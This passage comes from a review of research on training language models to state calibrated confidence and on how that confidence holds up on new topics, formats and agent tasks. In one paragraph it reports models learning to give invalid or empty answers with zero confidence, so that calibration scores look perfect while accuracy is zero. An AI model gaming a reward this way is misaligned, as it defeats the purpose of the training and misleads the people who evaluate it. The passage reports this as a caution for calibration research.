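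| Token probability of the answer, no training | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "True" after the answer, fine-tuned | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Constant confidence | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

Stated confidence was clearly the best method on Multi-answer. But on Multiply-divide it was no better than the constant by Brier score, had more than twice the constant's calibration error, and did worse than both token-probability methods. Lin and colleagues conclude that stated confidence generalises reasonably well to both groups, which seems generous for Multiply-divide.

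They also tested whether GPT-3 had simply learned that large numbers are hard. They fitted a logistic regression to the same training labels, using the number of digits, the operation and the number format as features, and compared it with a version of GPT-3 that stated its confidence in words. On Multiply-divide, the regression had a Brier score of 0.177 and GPT-3 had 0.127. On Multi-answer, they nearly tied, with 0.297 for the regression and 0.290 for GPT-3.

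This is good evidence that those three features don't explain the whole result, but it doesn't rule out that GPT-3 estimated the difficulty of questions better than the regression did. The training tasks include no questions about primes or perfect squares, so the regression couldn't learn how hard these are for GPT-3. GPT-3 had been trained on a lot of text about them before the fine-tuning, so it could have estimated that naming a number below 100 is easy without assessing whether its own answer was right.

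Lin and colleagues then trained on Multiply-divide instead. On Multi-answer, stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.407, slightly worse than the constant's 0.395. They point out that confidence above 50% was rare in the new training data, although GPT-3 got most kinds of Multi-answer question right more than half the time. The fine-tuned model also seemed to write only percentages it had seen in training.

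### What different shifts can reveal

CalibratedMath changed the topic, the difficulty and the share of right answers together, but these changes test different things. The earlier example can illustrate this, with model A giving every answer 60% confidence and model B giving 90% on easy-looking questions and 30% on hard-looking ones.

Suppose a new test contains 200 of the easy questions and 800 of the hard ones. Only the base rate (the overall share of right answers) has changed, falling from 60% to 42%. Model A is now overconfident by 18 percentage points, while B is still perfectly calibrated (author's arithmetic). A change in base rate therefore reveals miscalibration in a model that has only adjusted its average confidence, but not in one that recognises types of question.

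A test can expose B only if the difficulty changes in a way B can't detect, as in the earlier test with the cue reversed. A test with questions that are harder and also look harder is much weaker, because B would lower its confidence whether it was responding to their difficulty or only to their appearance.

When the test questions cover a new topic, the model can't rely on how often it was right about that topic in training, but it may still rely on cues to difficulty that the old and new topics share. For example, long, technical questions are often hard in both medicine and law. Changing the format tests whether the model has learned something about its answers or only how to respond in one format. The change could be from short answers to multiple choice, or from stating its confidence as a number to choosing which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly.

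### A reward for calibration

Lin and colleagues suggested reinforcement learning as a more flexible alternative to fixed labels. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, developed such a method, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of what could be wrong, and states a confidence $q$. With $z=1$ for a right answer and $z=0$ for a wrong one, its reward is

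$$R=z-(q-z)^2$$

The usual reward for training reasoning models is just $z$, so a lucky guess earns as much as an answer the model can justify. Under RLCR's reward, the best confidence to state is again the true probability $p$ of being right, which earns $p-p(1-p)=p^2$ on average. Because this rises with $p$, the reward gives no incentive to answer badly on purpose just to be certain of being wrong.

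Some other calibration rewards do create that incentive. Damani and colleagues replaced the squared error with a logarithmic penalty in a guessing game where the model could also give an invalid answer. The model learned to give the invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time. Its accuracy was 0, but its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect 0.00. When they rewarded calibration alone on real questions, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Calibration results therefore need to include accuracy as well.

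For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question comes with paragraphs from Wikipedia, and answering it normally requires facts from two of them. They removed both relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third, so that the training set would include questions the model had little chance of answering. They then tested the model on 1,000 other HotpotQA questions with all the relevant paragraphs present, and on six other datasets covering trivia, obscure facts, science, common sense and mathematics.

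| | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | Six other sets: AUROC | Six other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same model, token probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Same model, separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR was about as accurate on HotpotQA as the model trained for correctness alone (62.1% and 63.0%) and slightly more accurate on the other sets. Its AUROC hardly changed under the shift, but its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21, still about half the base model's.

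An ECE of 0.21 is easier to judge by comparison with a model that has no information about which of its answers are right. Suppose a model gave exactly the answers RLCR gave, but always stated 62% confidence, its accuracy on HotpotQA. On the six other datasets, its average ECE would be 0.24 and its average Brier score 0.25 (calculated here from the published accuracies), against 0.21 on both measures for RLCR. The base model's Brier score was 0.41, so most of the improvement over it could have come from lowering confidence to a sensible average. RLCR's AUROC of 0.68 is better evidence, because the constant model would score 0.5. It is also an average of separate AUROCs for the six datasets, so it can't simply reflect that some datasets are easier than others, although it can still reflect which questions within a dataset look easy.

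The results for the individual datasets fit this reading. RLCR's ECE was lowest on TriviaQA (0.06), where its accuracy was 61%, close to its accuracy on HotpotQA. It was highest on SimpleQA (0.34), where only 12% of its answers were right, and CommonsenseQA (0.30), where 91% were. With so few wrong answers on CommonsenseQA, the error there must be mostly underconfidence. The base model, which was overconfident nearly everywhere else, had an ECE of 0.00 on CommonsenseQA. Damani and colleagues argue that such good scores are luck, because a model that always claims near-certainty looks well calibrated wherever the questions are easy. RLCR's confidence scores were better at separating right answers from wrong ones on CommonsenseQA, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.62 for the base model.

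Missing paragraphs are another possible shallow cue. RLCR's AUROC was 0.80 on held-out questions with paragraphs removed as in training, compared with 0.69 when no paragraphs were removed. Part of the higher figure probably comes from detecting that evidence is missing. This is useful, but an outside reader could also detect it from the question alone.

Scores are not always worse on shifted questions. When Damani and colleagues trained the newer Qwen3-8B in the same way, its ECE was 0.23 in-domain, on HotpotQA, and 0.17 on the other, out-of-domain datasets. Its AUROC was 0.58 on HotpotQA and 0.71 on the others. They graded HotpotQA by exact string match, which can mark a right answer wrong because of its wording. A model can hardly predict such errors from the content of its answer. So a gap between in-domain and out-of-domain scores can also come from the grading.

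Two further checks suggest that RLCR's confidence reflects the particular solution as well as the question. When the model solved the same question 16 times, its confidence varied more than when it rated one fixed solution 16 times. Damani and colleagues also added up the confidence the model gave to the different answers it produced for one question. At most one can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 100%. On HotpotQA the totals clustered near 100%. On other datasets they were often higher, though less so than for the model trained on correctness alone. A model that was only good at judging difficulty could also pass this second check, for example by stating 50% whenever it wavered between two answers.

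### Confidence estimates added after training

Developers can leave the model unchanged and fit a separate predictor of correctness to its outputs, instead of training the model to state a confidence. Damani and colleagues trained such classifiers, each starting from a full copy of the 7-billion-parameter base model. Given a question and the model's solution, each classifier estimated the probability that the answer was right.

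On HotpotQA the classifiers did slightly worse than RLCR. When training used mathematics, however, the classifiers had a higher AUROC on mathematics questions than plain RLCR (0.78 against 0.67) and the same calibration error (0.10). On other subjects, the classifiers' AUROC fell to between 0.55 and 0.57, while RLCR's fell to 0.60. A developer who compared them only on mathematics questions would therefore have picked a classifier and got worse discrimination on other subjects.

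Testing on a single shifted dataset can be misleading. One HotpotQA classifier had the best ECE of any method on SimpleQA (0.06) but by far the worst on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (0.63), so a test on SimpleQA alone would have made it look excellent. The answers it rated were right 12% of the time on SimpleQA and 80% of the time on GSM8K, so it probably gave low confidence on both. This may be because it had learned from questions where missing paragraphs meant a likely failure, and neither dataset supplies any paragraphs.

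A simple probe, which predicts correctness from the model's final internal state, did no better, with an ECE of 0.10 on HotpotQA and 0.38 on the six other sets. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may carry over better to new datasets because it uses one network for both answering and judging, or because its confidence has to keep adapting as its accuracy improves in training. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. The reward had a larger effect than the instruction to analyse uncertainty. Adding the analysis to the correctness-only model lowered its out-of-domain ECE from 0.46 to 0.39, while RLCR without the analysis reached 0.26.

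### Why confidence stays at a few high values

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics questions with RLCR and four similar methods. Before training, the model gave almost all its answers one of a few high confidence values, and fewer than 5% had a confidence below 50%. The researchers call this starting distribution the confidence prior and argue that reinforcement learning has trouble moving away from it.

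An example shows why. Suppose the model has written an answer with a 30% chance of being right and can state either 90% or 30% confidence. The expected penalties are 0.57 and 0.21, as calculated earlier, so it should learn to state 30%. The network gives each confidence value a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Training changes the score $\eta_i$ of value $i$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

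Here $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model states value $i$, $u_i$ is the average reward for stating it, and $J$ is the average reward over all the values it might state. If the model states 90% in 99 of 100 cases and 30% in the other, $J$ is about −0.566, and the push towards 30% is 0.01 × 0.356, or about 0.004. If it stated both values equally often, the push would be 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09, about 25 times as strong (author's arithmetic).

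The model learns only from the confidence values it outputs, so a value it rarely outputs gets little reinforcement even when it is the best one. In these training runs, the model made eight attempts at each question. If it had a 1% chance of giving a confidence of 30% on each attempt, that value would appear at least once in only about 8% of these groups of eight. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that if the model outputs one value with probability $1-\varepsilon$, the total push on all the scores is at most $2\varepsilon$.

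They also calculate what this costs. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model states a value within $\delta$ of $p$ with probability $m_\delta$, its expected Brier score is at least

$$p(1-p)+\delta^2(1-m_\delta)$$

The first term is the unavoidable penalty. If a model's stated value is almost never within 0.3 of the right one, its total penalty is therefore at least about 0.09 above that minimum.

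The argument explains why learning is slow, but doesn't show that it is permanently blocked. Small updates toward a better confidence value still add up, and they grow as that value becomes more common. The proof also assumes that training can adjust each value's score separately, while in a real network one update affects many values in many contexts. Still, confidence did stay concentrated throughout the 160 training steps. With three of the methods, the model stated fewer than 5.3 different values on average in its eight attempts at a question.

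In the same three training runs, ECE fell from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14, while AUROC fell from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. On the test sets, however, RLCR raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82 on average over eight mathematics sets. The choice of questions may explain the difference, since the training runs kept only questions that the model got right in some attempts and wrong in others. That would leave out the very easy and very hard questions, which are the easiest to rank.

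The average of 0.82 is also raised a lot by scores on the AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year. RLCR's AUROC was 0.94 on both the 2024 and 2026 problems. In each test, the model attempted every problem 32 times, so at most one in 30 pairs of a right and a wrong attempt came from the same problem (author's arithmetic). A model could reach such a score just by recognising which problems are hard. On MinervaMath, a set of advanced problems, RLCR cut ECE from 0.48 to 0.23 but raised AUROC only from 0.61 to 0.62.

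MinervaMath is also the harder test in the comparison described at the start. RLCR's accuracy fell from 90.8% on Math500 to 51.8% on MinervaMath, but its mean confidence fell only slightly, far too little for the model to stay calibrated. The two sets cover the same subject but differ in difficulty and base rate.

### Broadening the range of confidence before reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues' remedy is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning, which they call CalibSFT. They have the model answer each training question 50 times and calculate the share of right answers, $s$. The target confidence for each response is halfway between that share and the response's own outcome:

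$$c^*=0.5\,s+0.5\,z$$

If the model gets a question right in 30 of 50 attempts, $s$ is 0.6, so right responses get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%. The average target is still 60%, so a model that can't distinguish its right attempts from its wrong ones does best by stating 60%.

The model always or never solved many of the questions, so 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1. The researchers took 349 examples for each of 100 target values so that training would cover the whole scale. They trained the model to imitate the reasoning only in correct responses, so that it would learn to give its errors low confidence without learning to repeat them.

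The test sets were the eight mathematics sets and eight sets of general questions, mostly about facts.

| | Mathematics: AUROC | Mathematics: ECE | General: AUROC | General: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| RLCR only | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

On general questions, CalibSFT alone nearly halved the calibration error but worsened discrimination, as one would expect if the model had mostly lowered its confidence. The balanced training data would encourage this, since its 100 equally common targets average about 50%. On GSM8K, where the model was right about 95% of the time, CalibSFT raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.31, so the model must have become seriously underconfident there.

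Adding CalibSFT before RLCR lowered ECE on general questions by 0.13 but raised AUROC by only 0.02. For the other four methods, AUROC rose by between 0.01 and 0.05. The full procedure improves both scores, but on questions far from the training material it mainly improves calibration. Half of each target is the question's success rate, so the procedure directly teaches the model to estimate difficulty. The average scores can't show how much the model also learned about individual attempts.

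The ranking of the methods again changed under the shift. Without CalibSFT, DCPO had the lowest ECE of the five on mathematics (0.12) but the second highest on general questions (0.32). ReDoubt, which trains for correctness first and confidence afterwards, had the third-lowest ECE on mathematics and the lowest on general questions. DCPO also had an ECE of 0.02 on DROP, a reading-comprehension set, because its usual confidence happened to match its 83% accuracy there, but its AUROC was 0.59. With CalibSFT, its AUROC on DROP rose to 0.76 and its ECE rose to 0.14, so a reader who looked only at ECE would have concluded that CalibSFT did harm.

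### From rating one answer to comparing two questions

The tests so far change the questions but not how the model is asked for its confidence. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, also changed the task. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B either to state a confidence with an answer or to choose which of two questions the model was more likely to answer correctly.

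The training questions came from three datasets: MMLU-Pro (college-level multiple-choice questions), GSM8K and TriviaQA. Steyvers and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and measured how many matched the most common one. They converted this output consistency into a confidence based on how often answers with the same level of agreement were right. Fine-tuning left accuracy almost unchanged, so a change in accuracy can't explain the results.

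GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence improved greatly on new questions from the training datasets. After it trained on GSM8K alone, for instance, its AUROC on that dataset rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and its ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04. The table gives its scores on three datasets it hadn't trained on: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MetaMedQA (medical questions) and LegalBench (legal questions).

| Stated confidence after training on | TruthfulQA: AUROC / ECE | MetaMedQA: AUROC / ECE | LegalBench: AUROC / ECE |
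|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.67 / 0.10 | 0.71 / 0.23 | 0.58 / 0.33 |
| Stating confidence | 0.73 / 0.18 | 0.75 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.20 |
| Comparing questions | 0.63 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.27 | 0.58 / 0.27 |
| Both tasks | 0.76 / 0.13 | 0.79 / 0.15 | 0.66 / 0.15 |

Training models to state their confidence also helped on new subjects, though much less than on familiar ones, and calibration on TruthfulQA got worse. Training them to compare questions didn't improve the ranking of stated confidence on any of the three sets.

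The reverse transfer mostly failed too. Models trained only to state confidence were no better at comparing questions and picking the one with the more consistent answers. On MetaMedQA, they became better at picking the question they answered correctly, and the score rose from 0.66 to 0.74, but they did not improve significantly on the other two sets.

If training had taught the model to use a single estimate of its own reliability, improving its stated confidence should also have improved its comparisons. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two separate routines. That is a reasonable reading, but fine-tuning can also make a model rigid about the form of its output, so it might have useful information that it fails to apply to the unfamiliar task. Training on both tasks improved GPT-4.1-mini's results on both, so the tasks probably share something. Joint training also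 improved Llama's stated confidence, but its comparisons were slightly worse than after training on comparisons alone (0.66 against 0.69).

Even successful transfer between these tasks would be limited evidence that the model can detect its own errors. In the comparison task, the model chooses a question before answering either, so it can do well by judging which one looks easier.

### Confidence in words

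Liu and Cohan found that hedging phrases such as "I think" change meaning from one task to another. One response is to train a model to use a small set of labels with fixed meanings.

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a model to express confidence with five labels, each standing for a fifth of the scale. Ordinary words such as "low" and "highest" worked very slightly less well than arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam". The labels apparently got their meaning from the fine-tuning rather than from everyday English, so the result is little evidence of whether a model's natural hedges are reliable. Labels didn't transfer consistently better than numbers. Their Brier score was worse on Multi-answer (0.290 against 0.220) and better on Multiply-divide (0.127 against 0.155).

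Wang and colleagues used RLCR to train a model to state low, medium or high confidence, and scored these labels as 25%, 50% and 75%. ECE was higher with labels than with percentages on mathematics (0.18 against 0.14), but lower on general questions (0.24 against 0.33). A scale that stops at 75% limits how overconfident a model can be, which helps on datasets where it often fails. With labels, the model was still worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones on these unfamiliar general questions, with an AUROC of 0.64 against 0.69 for percentages.

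### How far the new questions are from the training data

Whether these results count as generalisation depends on how much the test questions differ from the training questions. Researchers usually call a dataset out-of-distribution because it has a different name and stated subject, but its questions may still be similar to those used in training. Lin and colleagues concede that the content and format of their questions did not shift much, although GPT-3's accuracy did.

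MMLU-Pro, one of the three training sets in Steyvers and colleagues' study, includes questions on health and law, so the tests on MetaMedQA and LegalBench use new datasets but not entirely new topics. The multiple-choice format isn't new either. In Damani and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the training problems came from Big-Math, which includes problems from MATH and GSM8K. Damani and colleagues reasonably count tests on those two benchmarks as in-domain, but the scores are little evidence of performance on unfamiliar kinds of mathematics.

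Wang and colleagues' move from mathematics to general questions is a larger change of topic. But six of their eight general datasets consist mainly of short factual questions, so they are closer to one broad test of factual recall than to six independent tests. Most of the models were also less accurate on these questions than on mathematics, so lowering confidence overall would improve ECE on nearly all of these datasets.

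Results from Steyvers and colleagues indicate more directly that coverage matters. When they trained GPT-4.1-mini to compare questions from only one of their three training datasets, it improved little or not at all on the other two, and sometimes got worse. A model trained on trivia, for example, became worse at comparing school mathematics problems.

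## Working out which signal the trained confidence follows

Scores on new datasets show how well trained confidence works there, but not which signal it follows. Several signals are usually correlated. A model tends to be right when it keeps giving the same answer and when it does well on the topic, and agents often take fewer steps when they succeed. To find out which signal the confidence follows, researchers need cases where the signals would give different confidence levels, or a predictor that uses only the suspected signal. Two experiments from September and October 2026 show how to do this.

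### Accuracy and output consistency

Yax and colleagues trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. The models answered without writing out any reasoning, so the task mostly tested recall. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, the medical set MedMCQA and a set of arithmetic problems made for the study. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic set each had a four-option and a ten-option version, which made five dataset variants.

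A model assigns a probability to each option, so the researchers could calculate both signals exactly. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability of the correct option, and output consistency as

$$\text{Con}=1-\frac{H(p)}{\log M},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_{j=1}^{M}p_j\log p_j$$

Here $M$ is the number of options and $p_j$ is the probability of option $j$. Output consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it puts everything on one option. It doesn't depend on which option is correct, so the two signals can differ sharply. The table shows this for a question with four options, of which A is correct (author's arithmetic).

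| Probability of A, B, C, D | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |

In the top three rows, accuracy and consistency fall together, so confidence will look much the same whichever one it follows. Only the last row, where the answer is consistently wrong, separates the two. Confidence that follows consistency would be as high there as in the first row, while confidence that follows accuracy would be close to zero.

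Consistent but wrong answers can be common on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 several times on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. When the model's answers to a question mostly agreed, with a consistency score of at least 0.8, the answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Yax and colleagues kept these categories for testing: computer science, history and philosophy in MMLU-Pro; ophthalmology, physiology and skin in MedMCQA; and multiplication by a one-digit number in arithmetic. They also searched 10,000 possible splits for ones where each model was about equally accurate on both sides, and the average accuracy gap was at most 4.4 percentage points. A change in the base rate therefore can't explain much of what they found.

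The researchers added a small set of adjustable weights to each model and a probe, a simple formula that turns the model's final internal state into one number. They trained the weights and the probe so that this number would match the original model's accuracy on each question. The modified network could no longer answer questions, so it is best seen as a separate estimator that starts with all the information in the original model.

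On the test categories, the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after it. Some of this increase may come from the change in method, because the untrained models wrote a percentage and the trained ones used the probe. The untrained instruction-tuned models also received prompts without their usual chat formatting, which may have made their stated confidence worse. These problems don't affect the rest of the study, which tests which signal the trained confidence follows.

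### The U-shaped plots

Yax and colleagues plotted the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B against its accuracy on MedMCQA, and the points formed a U. Confidence was high where the model was almost always right, lower in the middle, and high again on many questions with near-zero accuracy. On those questions, the model reliably chose a wrong option. The same confidence values lay close to a straight line when plotted against output consistency, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for accuracy.

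The confidence also never fell below 25%, although accuracy often did. We would expect this from an estimate based on output consistency. When the model is least consistent, it is guessing among four options, and a guess is right a quarter of the time. Predicting a lower accuracy would require some indication that the option the model chooses most often is wrong.

The pattern reversed on the four-option arithmetic questions, where confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with output consistency. Across all ten models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.27 higher than the correlation with consistency on arithmetic and 0.12 lower on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA.

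Yax and colleagues suspected that the arithmetic questions were closer to the training material, so they tested every trained model on all five datasets. In models trained on arithmetic, confidence followed accuracy on arithmetic but output consistency on the other subjects. In models trained on MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA, it followed output consistency everywhere, including on arithmetic. Models could therefore predict accuracy only after training on very similar problems, which suggests that arithmetic doesn't make accuracy easier to predict in general.

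They then measured how far each of the 38,581 test questions was from its 100 nearest training questions, using a separate model that converts texts into points so that similar texts lie close together. The farther away a question was, the more closely confidence matched output consistency rather than accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, which means distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation (author's arithmetic). Part of this trend may reflect the difference between arithmetic, where the questions are all alike, and everything else.

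On every dataset, the models learned to follow output consistency early in training. Later, on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, their confidence came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but not on the held-out categories. A developer who checked only the training questions would have badly misjudged what the models had learned.

The probe read the model's final internal state, which directly determines the answer probabilities, so it may simply have copied them. To test this, Yax and colleagues repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network. The correlation between confidence and accuracy dropped from 0.73 to 0.55, but confidence on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA still followed output consistency more closely than it followed accuracy. On arithmetic, where confidence had followed accuracy more closely, the difference shrank from 0.27 to 0.02. Copying from the last layer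 therefore doesn't explain why confidence follows consistency.

### The signal that carries over to new topics

The ability to predict accuracy, which the researchers had trained, did not carry over to new material. They had originally worried that trained confidence might instead depend on shortcuts that fail on such material. Output consistency was less precise but worked on every subject. They call it a first-person signal because it reflects how settled the model is on an answer.

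This makes good results on a shifted test harder to interpret. If confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones on a new topic, it can't depend only on the model's record with the old topics. But the model may just be reporting how consistently it gives the same answer, in which case it will be highly confident in every answer it gets consistently wrong. Such a model has some self-knowledge, but not the kind people most need when it holds a false belief.

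The models were small and compressed, and the study covered only multiple-choice questions that they answered without reasoning. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found something similar with stated confidence in models that do reason. In 14 of 16 cases, confidence was more strongly related to whether the model later chose to commit to its answer or abstain than to whether the answer was right. Commitment isn't the same as output consistency, but both can be high for a wrong answer.

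Comparing two correlations also can't rule out that confidence on MedMCQA follows output consistency closely but still contains a little extra information about accuracy. One could test this by taking questions with the same output consistency and checking whether confidence is higher on those the model gets right. The second experiment holds cues fixed in this way.

### Predicting how an agent's attempt will end

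Hathidara trained an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B to state, at every step of a task, its confidence that the attempt would succeed. The agent worked in three simulated environments: ALFWorld (household chores described in text), TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (online shopping). The main reward for confidence was based on the squared gap between the confidence at each step and the final outcome, so every step of a successful attempt counted as a success.

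Confidence can rank these steps correctly for reasons that have little to do with how the attempt is going. Hathidara therefore calculates AUROC in four ways:

- Pooled AUROC compares any step from a successful attempt with any step from a failed one, even if the tasks differ.
- Between-task AUROC replaces the confidence at each step with the average for that task, so it measures only how well the agent ranks tasks.
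- Within-task AUROC compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, and averages over the tasks that have both.
- Depth-matched within-task AUROC compares only steps with the same number in attempts at the same task, such as the fourth step of each.

Confidence that depended only on the task would score exactly 0.5 on the last two measures, as in Bulut's comparison of attempts at one problem. Confidence that fell by a fixed amount at every step could score well on the within-task measure, because failed attempts tend to last longer, but it would still score 0.5 once the steps were matched for depth.

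On live ALFWorld tasks, successful attempts made up 20.1% of the untrained agent's attempts but only 5.7% of its steps, so they were about a quarter as long as failed ones (author's arithmetic). A score that just counted down with each step reached a pooled AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.740 for the agent's stated confidence. When only the first three steps were scored, the countdown's AUROC fell to 0.499, close to chance, so comparisons over those steps are much more informative.

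### Step number and output length as a baseline

Hathidara first trained the agent on recordings of earlier attempts. There was only one recording per task, so he could calculate only the pooled AUROC. As a baseline, he fitted a linear regression that predicted success from the step number and the length of the agent's output, without using the agent's confidence.

He also removed these two cues from the confidence itself. This means fitting a regression that predicts the confidence $c_i$ at each step from the step number $t_i$ and output length $L_i$, and keeping only the part it fails to predict:

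$$r_i=c_i-\bigl(\hat a+\hat b_1t_i+\hat b_2\log(1+L_i)\bigr)$$

If the remainder $r_i$ is still higher for steps that lead to success, the confidence contains some information beyond a simple effect of depth and length.

| Pooled AUROC | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence, trained | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
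| Step number and output length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Untrained confidence, both cues removed | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.509 |
| Trained confidence, both cues removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

In ALFWorld and TextWorld, a baseline using only how far the attempt had got and how much the agent had written could predict success better than the trained agent's confidence. The untrained agent's confidence was near chance, however, and some of the improvement from training remains after removing both cues.

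That surviving signal was unstable in ALFWorld. The table gives its value after 150 training steps, but it was 0.534 after 200 steps, no better than before training, and 0.633 after 300. The WebShop results are based on only about 20 successful steps.

The untrained model also had a useful signal that its stated confidence didn't reflect. Token entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and low entropy in the agent's output was associated with success. With both cues removed, the untrained model's token entropy had an AUROC of 0.707 in ALFWorld, 0.586 in TextWorld and 0.810 in WebShop. The trained confidence was clearly better only in TextWorld. In the other two environments, training may have done little more than teach the model to state information that was already available from its token probabilities.

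Using regression to remove cues can take out too little or too much. A linear regression removes only the part of the confidence that changes linearly with each cue. If an agent stated 90% for three steps and 10% from then on, its confidence would depend entirely on the step number, but the regression would leave some of that pattern behind. On the other hand, an agent that gets lost may both notice this and take more steps. The regression would then remove some of its genuine insight along with the effect of depth. Depth-matched comparisons avoid both problems for the step number, but they require several attempts at each task.

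### The format-only control

Training can also raise the scores by teaching a model to fill in the confidence field. Hathidara counted a missing or unreadable confidence as 50%. In one WebShop comparison, only 8% of the untrained model's replies had a readable value, so most steps were tied at 50% and the AUROC was almost certain to be close to 0.5. On the ALFWorld recordings, counting only the steps with a readable confidence raised the untrained model's AUROC from 0.517 to 0.610. More than half of the apparent gain there could therefore come from learning the format.

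A format-only control deals with this problem. Hathidara trained another live agent in the same way but without the calibration reward, so it was rewarded only for completing the task and for writing its confidence in the correct format. Any improvement that this agent shares can't be due to the calibration reward.

In live ALFWorld, the calibration reward itself improved how well confidence predicted success. Pooled AUROC over the first three steps rose by between 0.048 and 0.101 for four agents with different calibration rewards. It rose by 0.019 for the control, which could easily be chance. Format mattered less here than it had on the recordings, because the untrained live agent already wrote its confidence in the correct format 97.8% of the time.

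The calibration scores improved much more, but they are weaker evidence. ECE over all steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Hathidara points out that much of this improvement came from the agent learning how rarely its steps lead to success. Across the agents, between 4.6% and 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that always stated its own share as its confidence would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054 (author's arithmetic), the same range as the trained agents.

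### Gains between tasks and within them

The live agents attempted each task several times, so Hathidara could separate the ranking of tasks from the ranking of attempts at the same task. On 128 new ALFWorld tasks, between-task AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897 for the four trained agents, but only one increase was statistically significant. Before the experiment, Hathidara had chosen within-task AUROC, measured over the same steps, as the main test, and no agent improved on it. On the tasks that could be compared before and after training, it fell for all four agents, by 0.026 to 0.092.

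These within-task comparisons used only 7 to 13 tasks, and the upper ends of their 95% intervals were all close to +0.06, so they can't rule out a small improvement. The depth-matched changes were also small, and none was significant. One trained agent beat the format-only control by 0.127 within tasks, but that comparison used only five tasks.

The clearest change came at the first step, before the agent had received any feedback. Pooled AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700, while within-task AUROC remained at chance. After training, the agent's initial confidence therefore helped distinguish the tasks it was likely to fail from the others. In a separate check, the untrained agent had given a confidence of exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks when it always chose its most probable output.

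The training method helps explain this. The agent made six attempts at each training task. When all six failed, the reward pushed its confidence in that task down at every step, including the first, and there was no success to compare with the failures. To teach the agent to recognise a bad attempt, the reward would have to depend more on the difference between attempts at the same task.

Within-task AUROC rose in TextWorld, an apparent exception, but the gain isn't good evidence that the agent could judge its own attempts. On the tasks that allowed a before-and-after comparison, the rise was 0.265 at the first step and 0.070 over the first three. Across all tasks with mixed results, the trained agent's within-task AUROC over those three steps was 0.506, which is no better than chance, and the format-only agent's was 0.517. Hathidara doesn't attribute the gain to the calibration reward.

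Failure may also be unusually easy to predict in ALFWorld and WebShop. *Confidence Comes from Experience* left both out of its main comparison, which used much stronger models, because failure was so easy to recognise that simple self-assessment already did about as well as possible.

### Cue-only baselines for single answers

The same procedure works for ordinary questions. Researchers choose cues that a model could use without checking its answer, fit a predictor of correctness to those cues on one set of questions, and test it on another. They then compare the predictor's estimates with the model's confidence. Lin and colleagues' regression on arithmetic questions was an early example.

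Althoubi found that output length alone can be a strong baseline. On the competition problems of MATH-500, it had an average AUROC of 0.872 for models trained to reason and 0.878 for the others, although he had predicted that it would be a stronger cue for the reasoning models. Wang and colleagues' trained confidence had an average AUROC of 0.82 on mathematics. The figures aren't directly comparable because the models and the mix of questions differed, but a result like theirs is hard to judge without a length baseline.

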